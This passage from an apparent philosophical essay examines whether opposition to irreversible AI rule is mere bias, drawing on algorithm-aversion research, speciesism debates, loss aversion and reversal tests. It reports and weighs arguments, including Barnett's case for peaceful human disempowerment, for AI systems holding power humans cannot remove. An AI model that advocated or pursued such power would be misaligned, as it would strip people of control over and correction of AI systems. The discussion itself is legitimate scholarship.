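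In Chugunova and Luhan's study, more than 60 percent of people chose the algorithm over the human, whether or not the human had information that could lead to bias. The researchers had predicted that people would choose the human unless they had reason to fear bias. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent chose the algorithm less often. Participants' ideals of fairness and attitudes to risk did not explain the general preference for the algorithm.

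Once the money had been divided, people were slightly more satisfied with a human's decision than with the algorithm's, regardless of how the money was split. They were least happy with divisions that followed no consistent principle of fairness. So the same population preferred algorithms when choosing beforehand but preferred humans when judging the decision afterwards. A critic who wants to explain the preference for human decision-makers would have to specify which of these measures she means.

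In surveys about everyday decisions, people split almost evenly between human and algorithmic decision-makers. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), an article in a US law journal, argues that consumers prefer algorithms in a range of representative scenarios, and that cost, speed and accuracy strongly influence their choice. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* makes the same case and reports that 52.2 percent of respondents chose an algorithm overall. That result is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms, though it doesn't show much enthusiasm for them either.

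### What moves the preference

*Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) reports three experiments on decisions such as hiring and lending. In the first, 118 people imagined applying for a job and chose whether an experienced manager or an AI program would assess them. They rated the AI as more impartial, yet 76.7 percent chose the manager. They also thought they had a better chance of getting the job with the manager. One participant explained that a machine would not take their charm into account.

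The second experiment, with 369 people, made the human's bias explicit. The human was chosen by 63 percent of participants when the bias was in their favour and 19 percent when it was against them. A third group knew that the human was biased but not in which direction, and 63 percent of them chose the AI. The third experiment, with 318 people, made the bias less explicit by asking participants to imagine that others in their profession either respected them or looked down on them. The AI was chosen by 19.3 percent of those who imagined being respected and 41.4 percent of those who imagined being looked down on, so a majority of both groups still chose the human.

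Much of this looks like self-interest. Someone who picks a manager for being biased in her favour has not judged who makes better decisions. The group that did not know which way the bias went is more informative, because its members could not just choose the option that favoured them. Possible bias mattered a lot here but not at all to Chugunova and Luhan's participants, which is somewhat puzzling. Those participants may not have taken favouritism seriously, because its only possible basis was which painting a person had chosen.

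A larger survey was about government hiring. Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter and three colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they were to face discrimination from AI systems and from human recruiters. Half answered about AI first and half about humans first. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that people worried less about AI if they had already considered human recruiters, and its *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people who considered AI first became more worried about humans.

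The order of two questions does not affect whether an AI system discriminates. A critic could therefore cite the survey as evidence that irrelevant influences affect opinions on this subject, although in this case the influence made AI look better. Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI could dwell on the failings of human officials without showing that a particular system is fair.

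Other studies also found that preferences varied with the situation. Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants a real choice about donations, modelled partly on the trolley problem (whether to sacrifice one person to save several), and found that participants' own role in the decision influenced how much they wanted AI involved. In *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, participants saw a human and an AI disagree about an employee who refused to help a selfish colleague. They favoured the AI's judgement when it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it, but showed no preference when the AI condemned the refusal and the human approved.

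A single deep instinct seems unlikely to explain all of these findings. A critic could reply that instincts often depend on circumstances, just as people who fear heights are calm on the ground. But she would then have to say in advance what triggers the instinct, and the obvious candidates don't fit the findings well. If moral decisions trigger it, Chugunova and Luhan's participants should have chosen the human. If the presence of a machine triggers it, people should have distrusted the forecasting model before they saw it make mistakes. She could instead propose several biases that operate in different situations, but she would need separate evidence for each.

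The variation also suggests that the preference may partly reflect good reasons. Participants favoured the machine more when it was much more accurate and when the human was prejudiced against them, as people would if they were weighing evidence or their own interests. But the reaction to a model's errors still looks like a plain mistake.

### Woods on "robophobia"

In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods treats people's resistance to robots, algorithms and other nonhuman deciders as a bias. He calls it robophobia and argues that law and policy should correct it. In his view, people should judge an algorithm by whether it outperforms the current way of doing a task, but they demand near-perfection instead.

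Woods reports that patients prefer human doctors even when they learn that a computer is more effective, and that juries seem suspicious of documents that a computer has selected as evidence. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the governor shut down the company's test programme, although crashes with human drivers killed 1,010 people in the state that year and prompted no comparable response. Human drivers covered vastly more miles than Uber's test cars, however, which weakens the comparison. Woods also cites Tesla's figure of one accident per 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous features switched on, against a national average of one crash per 492,000 miles, but the Teslas had human drivers too.

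As with the identical CVs, Woods doesn't need an evolutionary story if performance is all that matters. He considers possible explanations of robophobia and concludes that none justifies it. He also accepts that his examples probably have different, if overlapping, causes, so he isn't proposing a single instinct.

Woods also gives reasons for caution. Algorithms can worsen racial and economic inequality, and the way the industry around them works is another concern. People also tend to rely too heavily on machines, even ones they distrusted at first, so in a gradual handoff early suspicion might give way to too much trust. He adds that some patients may be better off with human doctors who treat them with dignity and respect.

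Woods's argument is strongest for tasks with an agreed measure of success, such as detecting skin cancer or avoiding crashes. Governing includes many decisions like the division of earnings in Chugunova and Luhan's study, where people disagree about what counts as success. Someone who rejects AI rule is therefore not necessarily preferring a worse performer in Woods's sense, because there may be no agreed way to compare human and AI performance.

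### From single tasks to government

Choosing an algorithm for one task is also easier to reverse than accepting AI rule. Chugunova and Luhan's participants let an algorithm divide a small sum once. A hospital that used the surgery machine could switch it off the following week. Everyone in a country could therefore prefer algorithms for such tasks and still reject AI rule.

Some evidence suggests that people care about a human making the final decision. Bigman and Gray gave 100 participants three options for the risky surgery. Four wanted the machine to decide, 32 wanted the doctor alone to decide, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the machine's recommendation. In *Putting a human in the loop*, the share of choices favouring the algorithm rose by 7 percentage points when participants could adjust its recommendations.

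Even large trials of AI often leave the final decision with people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. The AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, contrary to what professional recruiters had forecast. But human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire, so the trial only tested AI as an interviewer.

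The aversion studies have the same limitation. Someone who refuses to let a machine decide on parole may only doubt that it can recognise remorse, and could in principle accept a wiser AI as a ruler. Stoeckel's survey is the closest to the question of government, but it was about the risk of discrimination in public-sector hiring, which a legislature could return to human recruiters. A survey about AI rule would have to make clear that nobody could take the power back. It would also need questions about human rulers whom nobody could remove, because otherwise an objection to permanent power would look like an objection to AI.

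## In-group loyalty

On the simplest debunking account, people prefer human rule because humans are their own group. Group loyalty depends on membership rather than merit, so people would favour human rulers whether or not humans ruled better. Their preference is therefore no evidence that human rule is better.

In-group loyalty is not completely off-track as a way of choosing rulers, because members of a group often share interests. A human ruler breathes the same air as her subjects and has children who will live under her laws. Trusting one's own kind is therefore a crude rule that has some value. It doesn't help in the imaginary country, where the AI systems have good aims by stipulation. It has also failed the many people whose human rulers starved them.

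The debunking argument is harder to apply to someone with a final preference for human rule. If she says she sides with humans because they are humans, she is giving loyalty as her reason, not mistaking it for evidence of something else. A critic then has to show that loyalty is a bad reason.

### The charge of speciesism

Speciesism means giving a being less moral weight merely because of its species. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he compared speciesism to racism and sexism. The physicist Max Tegmark recounts in *Life 3.0* that Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk argued about digital life at a party. Musk worried that digital minds might destroy what humans care about. Page reportedly saw digital life as the natural next step in evolution, and called Musk a speciesist for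 treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon. Musk has told the story in interviews and accepts the label. However, the two men were arguing mainly about what should become of humanity rather than who should govern it.

Matthew Barnett's version is more directly about government. He has called the attempt to privilege human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial moral perspective. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) defends what he calls peaceful human disempowerment, in which humans would lose most of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making to AI systems, but without violence and without losing their rights. He compares this to the landed aristocracy's loss of dominance during the Industrial Revolution, when many individual aristocrats still prospered.

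Barnett's central principle is that nobody should discriminate against cognitively sophisticated beings purely because of their substrate, the material they are made of. People let a child grow up, take on the freedoms of an adult and use them to become powerful. Barnett sees no justification for denying an AI system those freedoms because it isn't biological, if it has the kind of mind that entitles humans to them. He also imagines genetically engineered people who exist to serve their parents, who may forcibly rewrite any preference that gets in the way. Most readers would find this horrifying. Barnett thinks the most obvious difference between this case and much current thinking about AI alignment is the substrate.

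He grants that, in practice, freedoms should be extended to AI systems gradually, because people have long experience of how children turn out and very little of how advanced AI systems do. His charge therefore applies to a preference for keeping AI systems out of power permanently, whatever they turn out to be like, but not to most predictions or conditional preferences.

Even against her, the principle does not go as far as supporting AI rule. A child who grows up may vote, stand for office and get rich, but no adult has a right to power that nobody can take back. Treating AI systems like grown children would mean letting them compete for power on the same terms as everyone else. AI rule could still result if AI voters came to outnumber human ones, as in the gradual handoff that Bentham's Bulldog would welcome. Opponents would then have to explain why humans should keep a veto, and that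 is where Barnett's charge is hardest to answer.

Barnett claims that substrate is irrelevant. A debunker adds that people only think it relevant out of loyalty to the human species. Barnett's claim could be true even if nobody had ever felt such loyalty, so his argument is not a debunking argument. He is not fully impartial himself, since he gives extra weight to people who are alive today. Some would call that arbitrary too. He answers that morality is arbitrary anyway, and a defender of human rule could presumably give the same answer.

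### Favouritism for trivial reasons

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes for people to favour their own group. In experiments published in 1970, he told British schoolboys that he was dividing them by their estimates of the number of dots on a screen, or by their preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between two others, whom he knew only by a number and a group. The boys favoured their own group, although they gained nothing personally. They often accepted a smaller payment for their group if this widened its lead over the other one. Later experimenters found favouritism even when they openly assigned the groups by coin toss.

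These minimal group experiments help the critic because the boys had no differences in merit to base their favouritism on. If people favour strangers who share their taste for Klee, they might well prefer human rulers just because they are human.

More recently, Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey removed the groups. Their participants dealt with just one other person, and still gave less to someone whose choice of painting, dot estimate or coin toss differed from their own. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues repeated the dot version with an AI in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*. They showed 500 people in the United States a cloud of dots for a second and a half and asked whether there were more or fewer than a stated number. The stated number was correct, so neither answer was right. About half the participants believed another person had done the same task, and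 the rest believed an AI agent had. Participants then decided how many points, convertible into money, the other would receive if its answer matched theirs and how many if it did not.

The researchers had predicted that people would discriminate more against an AI that disagreed with them than against a human who did, but they found no such difference. On three scales from −12 to 12, where 0 means no favouritism, people in the AI condition averaged between 1.3 and 3.5 in favour of an agent that agreed with them, and people in the human condition scored very similarly. Trust in AI and attitudes towards it did not predict how much people discriminated.

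A trivial similarity increased participants' favour towards an AI about as much as towards a person. This doesn't rule out that people see AI as an outgroup, because no participant had to divide anything between a human and an AI. The scores compare how a participant treated an agent that agreed with her and how she treated the same agent if it disagreed, so someone who was equally mean to the AI in both cases would score 0.

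Shared politics seems to have a similar effect. In four studies with 1,752 people in the United States and Germany, Tobias Wingen and colleagues found that people trusted a language model more when they thought it shared their ideology, and that changing the model's supposed ideology changed how much they trusted it. *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), a collection of abstracts from a meeting of the European Association of Social Psychology, summarises the studies.

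Loyalty to other groups complicates the critic's argument, because humanity is only one of the groups a person belongs to, and most people seldom have a reason to think of it as a group. A conservative might feel closer to a conservative AI than to a socialist human, and loyalty could then make her prefer AI rule to rule by socialists. Loyalty to a country could have a similar effect. In the same EASP collection, Pierce Veitch and colleagues report that people who felt more threatened by rival groups were more in favour of deregulating AI. Messages about rivals' progress did not increase explicit support for deregulation, but they made people more willing to accept the repeal of existing rules. Deregulation falls far short of AI rule, although a gradual handoff could begin with it.

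### Prejudice against artificial minds

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much like the one with identical CVs. Participants saw the same photographs of people, but the researchers told some of them that they were looking at an advanced humanoid robot. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated their expected comfort at 7.01 with the human and 5.67 with the supposed robot.

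In another of their experiments, 610 people answered questions about the moral standing of robots, such as whether robots will always count for less than humans. Two days later they rated an employee in a shop. Among the 65 percent who had scored higher on the questionnaire, those who thought the employee was a robot gave ratings 1.27 points lower than those who thought she was human. Among the other 35 percent, the label made no detectable difference. This is good evidence for the critic's causal premise, because the gap appeared only in the people she would expect to show it. But the questionnaire measures something quite close to what it is supposed to explain, since people who think robots count for less will tend to rate robots lower, whatever made them think so.

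People's beliefs about robots' minds may also explain the gap. In a third experiment, participants read that robots of the near future would look and move exactly like humans, pass as human in long conversations and do everything human employees can. They still gave the robot 1.72 out of 10 for consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, compared with 7.01 for the human. When the researchers controlled for these ratings and for whether participants saw the employee as a living thing, they detected no further effect of the label on how participants rated her.

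De Freitas and colleagues interpret this as motivated denial, meaning that people refuse to credit robots with minds because they want to put their own species first. But participants were told that nobody could tell the robot from a human, and a reasonable person can still doubt that such a machine has experiences. Changing people's beliefs about robots' minds also changed their reactions. In a fourth experiment, 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who heard that robots could have conscious minds were more comfortable with a robot working in a shop (5.11 against 3.88), although they also felt more strongly that such robots blurred the line between humans and machines. If people's discomfort came purely from loyalty to their species, a lecture on consciousness should not have reduced it.

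One result does fit motivated denial. People who read that robots were dying in dangerous jobs thought the robots less able to understand that they were being harmed. A job's danger has no bearing on the worker's mind, so these participants probably believed what suited them. However, the researchers attribute this result to discomfort about exploiting the robots rather than loyalty to humans.

Joerling, Heuvinck and colleagues (2023), in *Technoism*, studied the attitude closest to the one the critic has in mind. In twelve studies with 3,274 participants, they found that some people dismiss objective measures of performance because they believe humans are generally superior. The tendency varied from person to person, so it would explain only some people's preference for human rule.

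In *Substratism* (2026), Ali Ladak and colleagues describe a suspected bias that has less to do with humans, a tendency to give AI systems less moral weight because they are made of silicon and wires rather than flesh and blood. They developed an eight-question scale to measure it in five studies with 2,129 participants. People who scored higher were more likely to put humans ahead of AI systems in moral dilemmas and donations, and also more likely to put animals ahead of AI systems. Their scores had little or no correlation with other prejudices or with the usual causes of prejudice.

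In-group loyalty does not easily explain either finding. Pigs are not part of our group, so loyalty to humans gives no obvious reason to favour a pig over a digital mind. In *Word*, a post about the history of the term "substratism", O'Toole (2026) quotes the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's summary of the research. According to her, participants imagined exact digital copies of humans and pigs, with the same capacity for pain, and favoured one biological human over about 1,000 digital ones and one biological pig over 1,000 digital pigs. The weak correlations matter because people who are prejudiced against one human group tend to be prejudiced against others. If substratism were the same tribal feeling directed at a new target, it should be more common among racists and sexists.

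A critic could instead attribute the preference to a bias against artificial things. But she would then have to show that this bias doesn't track the truth, and whether a mind runs on silicon may well affect whether it feels anything. She would also have to show that a lack of moral concern for AIs leads people to distrust them. Someone could refuse to rescue an AI from a sinking ship and still want it to govern, just as people rely on a calculator's arithmetic while thinking it has no moral worth.

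According to *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people also tend to judge all AI systems for the actions of one. They sometimes do this to humans too. In an older experiment, participants held a criminal's biological relatives morally responsible for his actions. With AI the inference may be more reasonable than it looks. Thousands of copies of one model can run at the same time, and rival companies train their models in similar ways, so misconduct by one system is some evidence about the others. Roy Schulman and colleagues, also in the EASP collection, found that people expect an AI's performance to vary less than a human's. As a result, they changed their minds faster about an AI than about a human when performance improved or declined. This difference disappeared when the researchers equalised the information about variability. The participants seem to have been drawing an inference, perhaps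 a bad one, rather than siding with humans.

Attitudes to AI have also changed quickly. The Sentience Institute, which surveys Americans about AI, found that moral concern for AI welfare was surprisingly high in 2021 and had risen significantly by 2023. An inherited loyalty to the species could not have weakened in two years, but people's ideas about what else deserves concern might have changed.

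### Children, dogs and clever monkeys

Loyalty to the species may not be simply inborn, because it appears weaker in children than in adults. Wilks and Caviola (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, told 207 children aged five to nine and 222 adults that two boats were sinking and they could save only one. Given a choice between one human and one dog, 85 percent of adults saved the human and 8 percent saved the dog. Among the children, 35 percent saved the human, 28 percent saved the dog and the rest could not decide. With 100 dogs in the other boat, 61 percent of adults still saved the single human, while 71 percent of children saved the dogs. The children favoured humans more clearly over pigs, but still much less than the adults did.

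Children and adults rated the intelligence and sentience of humans, dogs and pigs similarly, so a difference in these beliefs does not explain the results. The children also gave similar answers when asked what a man who always does the right thing would do. Wilks and Caviola suggest that children may start with a mild bias towards humans and that the much stronger adult view is probably an ideology that people acquire from society, perhaps in adolescence. They found no increase in the bias between ages five and nine, which fits a late change. But most of the children were white and came from cities, and those who regularly spent time with dogs valued them more, so children raised on farms might answer differently.

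Adults might also have saved humans because humans are cleverer. To separate the two reasons, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, told participants in the United States and Spain about a magical snowfall that had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. The people and monkeys could all feel pain and emotion equally. Participants again chose whom to save from sinking boats. In the table, −1 means everyone saved the person, 1 means everyone saved the monkey, and 0 means an even balance.

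| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person or equally clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Clever person or monkey cleverer than any person | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

The first row supports the critic, since the adults favoured the human even though the monkey was equally clever and equally able to suffer. But in the second row, the adults' preference nearly disappeared, and the children tended to save the monkey. Participants evidently cared about species, but they also gave a lot of weight to ability. This counts against the claim that people favour humans regardless of merit, particularly because supporters of AI rule usually argue that AI systems will be wiser and more capable than any human.

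Rescuing someone is different from accepting her as a ruler, and monkeys are different from machines. If culture teaches people to put humans first, the critic can still say that culture doesn't track the truth here, but she has to drop the claim that the attitude is a relic of evolution. She also has to consider whether adolescents learn something true when they learn that humans matter more.

### Williams and "The Human Prejudice"

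Bernard Williams accepted that people favour humans because they are humans, and denied that this was a mistake. In his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006), he began by rejecting the idea that humans matter to the universe. He thought nothing does, because the universe has no point of view. Humans matter to humans, and he thought people don't need a more impartial viewpoint to endorse this.

Williams then imagined the arrival of benevolent, reasonable aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that they need to be in charge and that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams asked whether opponents of speciesism would want us to join these aliens on principle. In a harsher version, the aliens are benevolent, fair-minded and well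 informed about human history, and they conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will not improve until we are removed. Williams thought the only question left to ask at that point was "Which side are you on?"

The milder story closely resembles AI rule, except that well-aligned AI systems might leave people's characters and cultures alone. Williams compared those who would resist the aliens to a people defending its identity against a power that wants to dominate or absorb it. He thought they would be appealing to an ethical idea everyone already uses. When a stranger is drowning, "it's a human being" is reason enough to help, however intelligent the stranger is. Because no other species on Earth can make the same appeal on its own behalf, people rarely notice that this is a form of loyalty.

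If Williams is right, tracing the final preference to loyalty does not discredit it. Similarly, pointing out that a man visits his mother in hospital out of love does not show that he is making a mistake.

Singer replied that people ask "Which side are you on?" in wars and in ethnic and religious conflicts to suggest that anyone who asks about right and wrong is a traitor. By that standard, a German who hid Jews from the Nazis was on the wrong side. Williams made the reply easier by stipulating that the aliens are fair-minded, because the resisters then can't say that the aliens have overlooked something.

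The philosopher Julian Savulescu answered Williams in a 2009 essay on what humans would owe to enhanced beings with abilities far beyond our own. He argued that belonging to the human species has no moral importance in itself, and that what matters is a being's traits, such as the ability to reason and act on reasons. On his view, humans could not dismiss the claims of superior beings just because they aren't human.

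### Racism and family loyalty

Both replies depend on comparing loyalty to humans with racism. Williams thought the comparison failed because racists rarely give "he's white" as their only reason. They also make false claims that would be relevant if true, such as that the other race is stupid or dangerous. Someone who helps a drowning stranger because he is human doesn't need such claims. Many racists do argue as Williams describes, but a racist could admit that he simply prefers his own race, and few people would think better of him for it.

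Other opponents of AI rights point to a difference between humans and AI that has no equivalent between races. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that a being must be conscious to be a person, and that current neural networks probably aren't conscious, given their architecture. They add that even if today's most advanced systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the swarm-like way these systems work makes the problem worse. If they are right, someone can deny AI systems personhood without any loyalty to humans. But their argument would not apply to a future AI that was conscious in the right way. It also has little bearing on who governs better, since an AI system with no rights and no feelings might still run a country well.

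A more relevant difference is that racial exclusion harms the people it excludes, whereas keeping AI systems out of government harms nobody if they have no interests. Barnett expects advanced AI systems to have rich preferences of their own, in which case excluding them may harm them. Even so, wanting one's own group to govern itself is different from wanting it to govern others. Under apartheid, white South Africans ruled over a majority that had no vote. People who want human rule mostly want humans to make decisions about human lives. The distinction would matter less in a society with millions of AI systems that had interests, because humans would then be governing them too.

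Family loyalty is a more favorable comparison for defenders of the preference. Most people think a father may save his daughter from a fire before he saves a stranger, even if he doesn't believe she is the better child. Critics can answer that the father shares a history with his daughter, while nobody has met more than a tiny fraction of the eight billion people alive. Defenders can point to loyalty between fellow citizens, who are also mostly strangers. But some critics of speciesism are suspicious of patriotism for the same reason, so this example will persuade only people who already accept patriotism.

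Family loyalty also has limits that most people recognise. A father may pay for his daughter's education, but if he is a judge he must not try her case, and if he runs a hospital he must not hire her ahead of a better surgeon. In those roles he acts for other people, who have no reason to accept a worse surgeon for the sake of his feelings. Someone who helps decide who will govern a country is in a similar position.

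### What loyalty can justify

Suppose that loyalty to humans is a good reason for some choices. In Williams's harsher story it is a reason to resist the aliens, because they want humans gone. The imaginary country has no such conflict of interests, because its AI systems are well aligned and govern better than humans. Someone loyal to humans presumably wants them to do well, so her loyalty seems to be a reason to prefer AI rule. Similarly, a father whose daughter needs an operation shows his love by finding the best surgeon, even if that means passing over his brother, who is also a surgeon.

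A defender can reply that loyalty sometimes justifies accepting a worse result. People hire a nephew to paint the fence even if he does it badly. But they live with the nephew's mistakes themselves. If human rule meant more wars and more wrongful convictions, the harm would fall on soldiers and prisoners, some of whom might not share the loyalty. It would be strange to justify a man's wrongful imprisonment by appealing to loyalty to humans, since he is one of the people that loyalty is supposed to favor.

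Human officials are not reliably loyal to humanity as a whole. Terence Dores Cruz and colleagues, in the EASP collection, asked nearly 5,800 participants to review an algorithm's recommendations about financial support for locals and immigrants. The reviewers often failed to correct the algorithm's errors and often made them worse, and their own error rates were no lower than the algorithm's. Democrats and Republicans were biased in different ways, and paying people to be accurate helped only a little. Someone who cares about all humans equally has to consider that human rulers often care most about their own party, class or nation.

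The defender of human rule has a stronger position if she is loyal to humanity as a self-governing group, and not only to the welfare of its members. People who want independence for their country often accept that a foreign power might administer it more efficiently. They want their people to go on acting together and making their own mistakes, which they could not do under foreign rule, however well they were treated. Williams's resisters seem to want something similar. Loyalty explains why she cares about this group's independence in particular, but she still needs a reason to think that independence is worth leaving some people worse off than they would have been without it.

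## Loss aversion and status quo bias

Someone with no special loyalty to humans might still refuse AI rule because humans hold power now and would have to give it up. On this explanation, she dislikes losing what humans already have, and she would defend AI rule just as firmly if she had grown up under it.

### How loss aversion works

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made loss aversion part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. They proposed that people judge an outcome by how far it departs from a reference point, which is usually what they already have. In a common version of the theory, a value function turns a gain or loss of size x into the value a person puts on it:

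- for a gain, v = x^α
- for a loss, v = −λx^α

The exponent α is a little below 1, so a second hundred dollars matters slightly less than the first. The coefficient of loss aversion is λ (lambda). When λ is 2, losing something feels twice as bad as gaining it feels good. If we ignore the exponent, someone with this λ refuses a coin toss that would win her $150 or lose her $100, because half of the gain is 75 and half of the doubled loss is 100.

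*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of the studies' designs made much difference to the estimates. Healthcare Economist (2024) compares this mean with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 2.25 and with two earlier meta-analyses. Neumann and Böckenholt found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, in 33 studies of consumers choosing between brands. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31 in 17 studies of lotteries.

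Researchers also disagree about how general loss aversion is. In some laboratory samples, about a quarter of people are gain-seeking, meaning they weigh gains more heavily than losses. Most of this work concerns money or consumer goods, so we can only guess whether its estimates of loss aversion apply to self-government.

### The same choice from two starting points

Suppose that by moving from human rule to AI rule, a country would gain 10 units of welfare and lose 6 units of self-government, on a common scale. If people count gains and losses equally, the move is an improvement of 4. If they count losses double, it feels like 10 − 12 = −2, and they refuse.

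Suppose that people in a neighbouring country were born under AI rule, and someone offers them human rule. They would gain 6 and lose 10, which feels like 6 − 20 = −14, so they refuse too. The two countries have the same values and the same two options, so their different starting points explain why one keeps human rule and the other keeps AI rule.

Altman's remark about a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency, control and voice presents the cure as a gain and giving up agency as a loss. For people who already lived under AI rule without cancer, the reverse offer, agency in exchange for the return of cancer, would also be very unappealing.

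The result depends on the size of λ, however:

| Estimate | λ | Human rule to AI rule | AI rule to human rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss aversion | 1 | +4.0 | −4.0 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | +2.1 | −7.1 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, lower | 1.49 | +1.1 | −8.9 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, higher | 1.73 | −0.4 | −11.3 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | −1.7 | −13.6 |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | −3.5 | −16.5 |

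At the two lowest estimates of λ above 1, people in both countries choose AI rule. People in the first country refuse it only if λ exceeds 10/6, or about 1.67. Loss aversion of ordinary size therefore stops people from switching only when the gain is less than about twice the loss.

Supporters of handoff usually expect much more than that. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it could add orders of magnitude more welfare than humans have experienced in all of history. Someone who believed this, and cared about it, would accept AI rule even if she counted losses double. So a critic who blames loss aversion has to assume that opponents of AI rule expect fairly modest gains from it.

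The value of 6 for self-government is also an assumption. Someone who values it at 15 would be right, by her own values, to keep human rule. But if she had been born under AI rule and counted losses double, she would have refused to leave it, because 15 − 20 = −5. Her answer depends on where she starts, though in the first country it happens to be correct.

### Evidence of status quo bias

Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an arrangement because it already exists. Loss aversion is one source of it, since almost every change brings some losses. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews several studies of the bias, one of which closely resembles the case of the two countries. Researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had much more reliable service than the other. In the group with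 reliable service, 60.2 percent chose the combination they already had and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 percent chose the combination they already had and 5.8 percent chose the other group's more reliable service.

Some of those customers may have had good reasons. For example, a household used to power cuts might own a generator. But in another study, which used a hypothetical choice, an investment became much more popular when researchers described it as the one the participant already held, even though they had told participants that switching would cost almost nothing.

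Preferring what one has can be reasonable. In a third study, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90 percent declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown fond of their gifts. If people are fond of self-government in the same way, their distress at losing it would be a real reason against a handoff. But someone judging whether a handoff would be good overall has to estimate how much distress it would cause, and her own fondness is not enough to go on. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions will last. Children born after the handoff might not feel the loss at all.

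### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to detect status quo bias in people who oppose raising human intelligence by genetic or other means. Their reversal test has four steps:

1. Someone judges that changing a parameter in one direction, such as raising average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her about a change in the opposite direction, such as lowering it.
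3. If she thinks this would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side.
4. If she cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The rationale for the test is that few of a parameter's many possible values are better than all their neighbours, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them.

No published author appears to have applied this test to AI rule. The test requires a parameter that can be raised or lowered, and the choice between human rule and AI rule is binary. The share of government decisions that AI systems make and humans cannot overturn is also unsuitable, because it is zero under human rule and cannot go lower. A better parameter is the amount of work that governments leave to automated systems, such as checking benefit claims for fraud.

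Under Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, someone who thinks it would be bad to give AI systems more work must say whether governments should give them less. She passes if she says yes. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass in this way, since he opposes genetic enhancement and also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

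If she says no, she can explain that software is good at checking claims but bad at sentencing criminals. That explanation is reasonable, but it commits her to allowing more automation as the software improves. It is harder to justify opposing each extension of automation beforehand and then finding the new level exactly right.

Even a failed test would not tell us much about AI rule. The question was about a little more automation under human rule, and Bostrom and Ord concede that their test is less conclusive for very large changes. The test also covers only consequences, so it does not apply to someone who thinks that AI systems have no right to govern. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to meet the burden of proof.

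### The double reversal test

A defender of the status quo might say that the present level isn't ideal but that changing it would be costly or risky. Bostrom and Ord's second test is meant to account for such reasons. In their story, a poison in the water supply will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy can raise everyone's intelligence just enough to compensate, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. Since the therapy is permanent, people will become cleverer than they were originally unless they prevent it, for example by poisoning the water again.

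Hardly anyone would want to do that. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise here, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been good even without the poison, because the expected consequences are much the same.

Nobody seems to have published a version of this test for AI rule either, but one can be constructed. Suppose an epidemic damages the judgement of a country's judges, ministers and voters, and the country permanently puts well-aligned AI systems in charge. Because a confused population is hard to govern, the AI systems only manage to keep government as good as it was before the epidemic. Then the epidemic ends. With healthy citizens, the AI systems will govern better than anyone ever has. The citizens cannot remove them, but would it be good if the AI systems gave power back and government returned to its old standard?

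Someone who would have accepted the AI systems during the epidemic, and would want to keep them afterwards, has a strong reason to think that AI rule would have been an improvement even before the epidemic. If she rejects AI rule today, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

But this version is easier to resist than the original. Some people would put up with worse government during the epidemic rather than accept rulers whom nobody can remove, so they would never face the question of whether to restore human rule. Others would accept the AI systems and later want power back, which is not absurd in the way that poisoning the water is, because people generally expect emergency powers to end with the emergency. The gene therapy preserved what mattered about the old situation, whereas the AI systems preserved the quality of government but took away self-government. The citizens would also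 have watched the AI systems govern for years, which would give them important evidence that nobody has today.

### Transition costs and risk

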